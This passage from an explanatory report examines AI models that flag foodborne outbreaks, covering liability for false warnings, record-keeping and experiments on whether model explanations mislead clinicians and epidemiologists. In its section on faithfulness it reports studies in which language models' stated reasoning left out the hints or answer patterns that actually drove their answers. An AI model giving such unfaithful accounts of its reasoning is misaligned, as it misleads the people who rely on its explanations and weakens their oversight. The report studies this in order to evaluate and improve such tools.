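The tomato growers' experience is the main argument for caution. Anthony DiMare, whose family's company sued over the 2008 warnings, told Congress that shipments stopped and customers turned trucks away (HortiDaily, *Tomato growers lose millions thanks to false FDA warning*). A warning can ruin a company, and under *Seaside Farm* and *Dimare Fresh* the government would probably not have to pay, even if it had named the wrong company.

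The two sides are partly arguing about different situations. Marler mainly objects to officials withholding names they already know, while the growers objected to a warning based on a mistaken suspicion. An agency could satisfy both by naming companies promptly once interviews and supply records agree, and not naming any on the basis of a model's count of complaints. The hard cases fall in between, such as an outbreak of a deadly infection in which three patients remember the same brand.

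### What records should an agency keep?

In Seaside's case, the government handed over more than 25,000 pages, including internal deliberations, daily situation reports and emails. If a model had helped to produce the warning, those papers might not have been enough to explain the mistake. An agency would also need to keep the following:

| Record | What a court or auditor could check |
|---|---|
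| Every complaint as it arrived, including those the tool did not flag | Whether the model misread or missed something |
| Model version, prompt, settings and alert threshold | Whether a known fault or a recent change explains the error |
| The model's output and what the analyst saw on screen | Whether the analyst could have noticed the mistake |
| The analyst's decision and reasons, with the time of each step | Whether anyone checked the flag, and how |
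| Other evidence at the time, and tests still under way | Whether the warning was reasonable when the agency issued it |
| Messages to and from the company | Whether the company had a chance to correct the error |

The agency has to save the model's output as well as its version, because developers withdraw old models and the same model can produce different outputs from the same prompt.

The records also have to show what officials knew at the time. In the Bavarian case, documents suggesting that the company had pasteurised some of its sausages appeared only during the lawsuit, so they did not count against the officials. Analysts should therefore write down their reasons when they decide, before anyone knows whether the flag was right. They should do the same for flags they reject, because otherwise an auditor could not tell whether an analyst had considered the flag or never read it. Writing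 down reasons for 100 flags would take 50 minutes at 30 seconds each.

Complaints contain medical details, so an agency can't keep them forever or let everyone read them. But it should not delete them too soon, because lawsuits can come years later. Seaside sued almost three years after the tomato warning, and the growers in *Dimare Fresh* sued more than five years after it.

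## Do a model's explanations help epidemiologists or mislead them?

Nobody seems to have measured whether a model's explanations help epidemiologists make better decisions. In the closest experiments, which involved clinicians, explanations tended to make them more confident without making them clearly more accurate. In a study of chest X-rays, written explanations made doctors and medical students more likely to accept wrong advice. This risk may be greater in outbreak work, where most of a model's flags can be false and staff may never find out which ones.

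### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a diner complains to a health department: "Three of us shared the oysters on Friday. By Saturday lunchtime two of us had diarrhoea." A model flags this as a possible outbreak. The flag could come with any of these explanations:

| Kind | Example | What an epidemiologist can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted passage | "two of us had diarrhoea" | Whether the complaint contains the words and the model understood them | Relevant words that the model left out |
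| Feature weights | Diarrhoea +0.3, two people ill +0.2 | Whether the score depends on sensible things | Whether the score is right |
| Written rationale | Two people who shared oysters fell ill the next day, which fits a foodborne infection | Each factual statement | Whether these reasons produced the flag |
| Visible chain of reasoning | Several paragraphs that the model writes before its answer | Where a misreading first appears | Influences that the model never wrote down |

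Quoted passages are the easiest to check, but they can mislead by omission. In the Yelp review described earlier, the highlighted lines left out the carrot juice that the diner blamed.

Feature weights often come from a method called SHAP, which divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. The SHAP value of fact *j* is the average change in the prediction when *j* is added to every possible set *S* of the other facts:

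*φⱼ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* with *j*) − *f*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of facts and *f*(*S*) is the prediction based on the facts in *S*. Suppose a model predicts an 18% chance of a large outbreak when given no facts, 24% given that patients have a fever, 40% given that some are in hospital, and 60% given both. Fever adds 6 points on its own and 20 points on top of hospitalisation, so its SHAP value is the average, 13 points. Hospitalisation adds 22 points on its own and 36 on top of fever, so its value is 29 points. Together the two values account for the full rise of 42 points. An epidemiologist can tell from them that the model relies heavily on hospitalisation, but not whether the prediction is right or whether hospitalisation causes outbreaks.

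There is less evidence about visible chains of reasoning. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) draws a parallel with clinical studies, in which almost every kind of explanation changed how much weight clinicians gave to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. Those studies concern explanations produced after the decision, so the parallel is plausible but unproven.

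### Tests with public health staff

In *Protocol-aware epidemic forecasting across heterogeneous public health surveillance systems*, Hu, Han and Liu (2026) come closest to an experiment with epidemiologists. They showed 12 practitioners, including epidemiologists and hospital capacity managers, 30 past situations in which late or revised reports had distorted the latest US influenza figures. The practitioners rated forecasts from three systems, two of which supplied only numbers. The third, EpiMap-LLM, added a two-sentence rationale, for instance that a recent fall probably reflected disrupted reporting and that the underlying trend was still upward.

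Practitioners gave EpiMap-LLM an average trust rating of 4.25 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.60 and 2.35 for the other two. They also found it clearer and felt more confident about acting on it. But nobody rated its forecasts without the rationale. EpiMap-LLM's forecasts were also the most accurate in the researchers' other tests, so the higher ratings could reflect the rationale, the more accurate forecasts, or both.

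The study also did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. In tests on sudden rises in hospital admissions, 31% of EpiMap-LLM's alerts were false, and it missed 28% of the rises. In daily use, the false alerts would also come with confident rationales. Hu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and want larger studies in real surveillance work.

A Swedish project on explainable outbreak detection has not yet shown whether explanations help epidemiologists. *Explainable AI for Disease Outbreak Surveillance*, by Hashemi, Litinska and colleagues, describes plans to use SHAP and similar methods to explain unusual patterns in health data, but the page, last updated in December 2025, gives no results. A fuller plan, *Explainable and Just AI in Data-Driven Disease Surveillance*, from Sweden's academic supercomputing service, NAISS, runs to June 2027. It includes a legal analysis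 and language models that explain unusual patterns in requests for health advice, but mentions no experiment with users.

Members of the project team also supervised Du's (2026) master's thesis at Lund University, *An Explainable AI and LLM-Assisted Framework*. Du used records from 252,472 Swedish households to predict whether Covid would spread within a home, then had five language models turn the SHAP values into plain-language accounts of ten cases. The accounts received perfect scores on most measures. But a specialist judged epidemiological plausibility for only one of the five models, and the thesis did not assess the decisions of people who read the accounts.

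The predictions behind these texts were weak, with an AUC of 0.645 for households, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a language model can accurately describe a poor prediction. Du's scoring rules penalised any account that treated a SHAP value as a cause of infection. Yet Du also uses SHAP values in the thesis to call low income a "driver" of transmission, which suggests that even a careful reader can easily make this mistake.

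### Effects on trust

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviewed research published up to March 2023 and found ten studies that measured clinicians' trust. In five studies, explanations increased trust. In three they had no significant effect, and in two they could raise or lower trust, depending on how clear and coherent the explanations were. Every study had at least a moderate risk of bias. In one, physicians and pharmacists sometimes skipped the explanations or used them only to confirm what they already thought.

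Trusting a model more is useful only when its advice is sound, and interviews are a poor way to find out whether it is. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The clinicians looked at alerts about deteriorating patients, for which two methods gave conflicting explanations. This did not worry them much as long as the alert was accurate. The alerts were accurate in both scenarios, so the interviews do not show how the clinicians would respond to a persuasive explanation of a wrong alert.

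Rahman and colleagues also concluded that explanations matter most when a tool is new. As clinicians learn from experience when the tool is right, they need the explanations less.

### Effects on average accuracy

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues measured performance as well as opinion in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images at each of three stages: unaided, with a model's prediction, and with the prediction plus an explanation that compared parts of the scan with the model's training images.

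| Stage | Average error | Agreement with the model | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 23.5 days | 35% | 3.18 |
| With predictions | 15.7 days | 70% | 3.33 |
| With predictions and explanations | 14.3 days | 73% | 3.39 |

The predictions made a clear difference. Adding explanations brought a further improvement of 1.4 days, which could easily be chance (p = 0.6). Confidence rose significantly with explanations, but trust in the model and reliance on it did not change significantly.

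Results varied widely between participants, and some did worse with explanations than without. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Participants who said the explanations had helped them did tend to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit, so a department could not choose in advance which staff should see explanations.

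The study was small, and all participants went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye. The model's error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better on average by copying it.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) had earlier found the same gap between confidence and performance in skin cancer diagnosis. Explanations made clinicians trust both the system and their own diagnoses more, but did not make those diagnoses more accurate.

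### When the model is wrong

An explanation could improve decisions when the model is right and worsen them when it is wrong, leaving the average unchanged. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment designed to separate these effects, with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays: 20 with only a model's suggested finding, 20 with a heat map of the areas that influenced the model, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

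Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with only a written explanation than with both an explanation and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone.

Written explanations did the most harm when the model's suggestion was wrong but the facts in the explanation were largely correct. Participants were then about 10% more likely to agree with the model than if they had seen no explanation. Checking each fact in an explanation gives little protection in such a case, as with ChatGPT's answers in Brown County.

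Participants still liked the written explanations best. On average, they thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were the same model. A department that chose a tool based on which explanations its staff preferred might therefore choose the riskier one.

Explanations that combined text with a heat map worked well when they were accurate for correct suggestions and inaccurate for wrong ones. But users can't rely on a model's explanations to be inaccurate whenever its suggestions are wrong.

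Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran a larger study, which Nature Medicine published in August 2026. In the first of two experiments, 623 people with no medical training judged whether skin marks were melanoma or harmless moles. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten. The preprint reports these changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the AI's output:

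| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations produced both the largest gain and the largest loss in accuracy. They raised the average because the AI was right five times out of six. The quality of the explanations did not seem to matter much to these readers. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), people often found vague or generic rationales more convincing.

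In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Without help, they were right on their first choice only 11.5% of the time. A plain prediction raised this by about 26 percentage points and a written explanation by about 18, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them.

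That conclusion is only partly convincing. Medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did on the same task, which supports it. But the physicians started with few correct answers, and one who switched from a wrong diagnosis to the AI's equally wrong one would have been misled without becoming less accurate.

When the AI's answers came with written explanations, the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the answer before making their own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to an initial diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer.

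Experience seemed to help in a smaller study too. In *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making*, Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero (2026) had 17 clinicians use two versions of a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One version gave a fixed summary of the main factors, and the other let users explore the model's output. Average accuracy was almost identical, at 72.5% and 74.5%, but accuracy fell by 40 points on one type of wrong prediction.

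Clinicians with intensive-care experience resisted the wrong prediction 86% of the time with both the fixed summary and the interactive version. Less experienced clinicians resisted it 50% of the time with the fixed summary and 20% with the interactive version. These percentages represent only a few people. Both versions included explanations, so the study cannot show how the clinicians would have done with the prediction alone.

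Overreliance is common enough to plan for but not inevitable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies. Ten described overreliance or similar biases, while others reported clinicians who dismissed alerts or trusted the AI too little.

### What carries over to outbreak work

Fluent text probably persuades epidemiologists as well as doctors, since both read the same kind of prose. Epidemiologists' experience may protect them, but outbreak work often brings in people from other roles, such as the immunisation nurse who interviewed *Cyclospora* patients.

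Average results are much less likely to carry over, because the clinicians' models were right most of the time. If one review in a hundred describes illness, only about 11% of a good model's flags may be correct. Compared with a plain prediction, a written explanation gave Xu and colleagues' lay participants an extra 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost them an extra 6.5 when it was wrong. If a share *p* of flags is correct, the net effect is

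4.8*p* − 6.5(1 − *p*)

which is positive only when *p* is above 58%. At 11%, average accuracy would be about 5 points lower with the explanation than without it. This is not a forecast for epidemiologists, who know more than the lay participants and would probably grow suspicious of a tool that was usually wrong. It does show that an explanation can help in a clinic and do harm in a stream of mostly false flags, even if people respond to it in exactly the same way.

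Outbreak staff also get less feedback than doctors on whether their judgments were right. A dermatologist can compare a diagnosis with a biopsy within days or weeks. Investigators never identified a germ in New York's three Yelp outbreaks, and the FDA ended 2025 with thirteen unsolved outbreaks. If staff dismiss a flag, usually nobody investigates it, so they don't learn whether they were right. The intensive-care clinicians expected to learn from experience when to rely on a tool, but outbreak staff could use one for years without getting enough feedback to learn this.

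Outbreak investigations offer more chances to correct a mistake than a single diagnosis from a photograph, because several people review interviews, supply records and laboratory results that arrive over several weeks. But an early hypothesis also influences which evidence people collect. In 2008, CDC's questionnaire about a *Salmonella* outbreak included tomatoes but not peppers. A model's well-written rationale for suspecting tomatoes could lead to the same omission. Staff could write down their own hypotheses before reading the model's, a precaution that would take little effort.

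Text also has an advantage over X-rays because a reader can check a quoted passage against the original complaint in seconds. Quoted passages may therefore be safer than written rationales in outbreak work, but none of these experiments tested them.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Readers can judge from the text alone whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports what determined the model's output. In Xu and colleagues' study, one model made the prediction and another, GPT-4V, gave reasons why it might be right. Those reasons did not describe how the first model had reached the prediction.

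Researchers can test whether a model's explanations are faithful by changing one thing in the input. If the change alters the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Across the tests, such changes cut accuracy by as much as 36%.

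In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that produce a long chain of reasoning. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the questions had nothing to do with outbreaks, so the rates for a current model reading complaints could be quite different.

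The same test would be easy to run on outbreak text. Researchers could give a model a complaint about a breakfast cereal, once by itself and once with a news story about other customers falling ill. Suppose the model flags the complaint only with the news story, but its rationale includes only the vomiting and the timing. An epidemiologist would mistake the flag for independent evidence when the news story prompted it.

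Feature weights can be unfaithful too. Rahman and colleagues' two methods listed different main factors for the same alert, so at least one explanation was incomplete. A faithful explanation can still support a wrong answer, but it exposes a bad reason, giving the epidemiologist grounds to reject the flag.

### A fluent account of 61 records

In *Explainable machine learning framework for foodborne disease outbreak prediction in Eastern Province*, Al-Ansary, Berekaa and colleagues (2026) built one of the few systems for foodborne illness that combine a prediction, SHAP values and a language model's account of them. They used 61 records of foodborne illness events from 12 Saudi cities between 2021 and 2025.

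The researchers labelled an event an "outbreak" if it had more than seven cases, which gave 11 outbreaks. By the usual definition, two linked cases are enough, so the system predicts whether an event was large. Its inputs include the numbers of male and female patients. If the records gave everyone's sex, adding those two numbers would show whether the event had more than seven cases, without any model. The inputs are also known only after someone has counted the patients, which is too late for an early warning.

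The main model classified 85% of the 13 test records correctly. But if two of the 13 were outbreaks, as the overall proportion suggests, a program that labelled every record "no outbreak" would also have scored 85%. In repeated tests on different subsets, the average AUC was 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 1.00. When the researchers trained the model on four years and tested it on the fifth, the average AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

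They then produced SHAP values for a single outbreak in the city of Dammam. Length of hospital stay had a value of 0.78, ten times that of fever, the next largest positive factor. The system passed its results to Mistral, a language model running on a local computer. Mistral's account suggested that the outbreak might have resulted from long hospital stays and could involve infections caught in hospital.

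Mistral's explanation almost certainly reverses cause and effect, because people with severe food poisoning stay in hospital longer. A SHAP value describes how a feature affected the prediction, but Mistral presented the length of hospital stay as a possible cause of the illness. An investigator who believed this explanation might inspect hospital wards instead of kitchens.

The account also referred to similar food supplies and strong links between the cities, which would put neighbouring cities at risk. The researchers had set the strength of those links by judgement, without measuring travel or food deliveries, but the account left out this uncertainty.

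The researchers sensibly told Mistral not to invent numbers or diagnoses, used settings that make its output repeatable, and had software check that it recommended only approved actions. But no check covered its claims about causes, and repeatable settings don't prevent errors in those claims because they produce the same mistake every time.

Al-Ansary and colleagues call the system a proof of concept, not an early warning system, and say that future work should test the explanations with users. But an official who received only Mistral's paragraph would see neither caveat. Each explanation should at least come with the number of past outbreaks it is based on and the model's accuracy on years outside its training data.

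### A trial with epidemiologists

A trial with about 100 epidemiologists and environmental health officers could settle much of this. Each would assess 40 old signals from health departments' files, chosen because later evidence clearly showed what happened. The model should be right on 20 of them and wrong on the other 20, and its errors should include both false alarms and missed outbreaks. The files should not be public, so that the outcomes cannot have been in the model's training data.

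For each signal, the trial would work as follows:

1. Participants read only what was available on the day the signal arrived.
2. They record the probability of an outbreak, the food they suspect and what they would do next.
3. They see the model's verdict alone, or with quoted passages, a written rationale or both. Each participant gets ten signals in each condition, and the signals rotate between conditions from one participant to the next.
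4. They answer the same questions again.

The explanations should be the model's own, because errors that researchers invent may be easier to spot. Researchers could measure the effect of order by showing a second group the verdict before they give their first answers.

The main result should be the share of correct next steps when the model is wrong, comparing written rationales with quoted passages. Suppose the researchers want to detect a fall from 70% to 60%. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgements needed in each condition is roughly

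(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 353

Each participant would judge five wrong verdicts per condition, so 71 people would be enough if the judgements were independent. Recruiting 100 would leave some margin for dropouts and for signals that mislead nearly everyone.

The researchers should also score the probabilities. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where an outbreak counts as 1 and a false alarm as 0. Lower scores are better, so someone who gives a false alarm a 20% chance of being an outbreak scores 0.04, compared with 0.64 for someone who gives it 80%. Trust ratings would be worth collecting, but only as a secondary result.

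Reporting right and wrong verdicts separately would let each department weight the two figures by its own system's precision. But people might behave differently when nearly every flag is false, so another group should review a set in which nine in ten are false. Solved cases are also likely to be clearer than unsolved ones, so the results could overstate how well participants would do in practice.

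A live trial that counted outbreaks would take too long. New York found about one outbreak for every 850 complaints in its Yelp system, so finding 20 outbreaks would take about 17,000 complaints, or about eleven years at the city's earlier rate. A shorter live trial could randomly show or hide the rationale for each flag and record what staff did next. Investigators would then follow up a random sample of the dismissed flags, without knowing which had come with a rationale. Otherwise they would learn whether a flag was correct only when staff had believed it.
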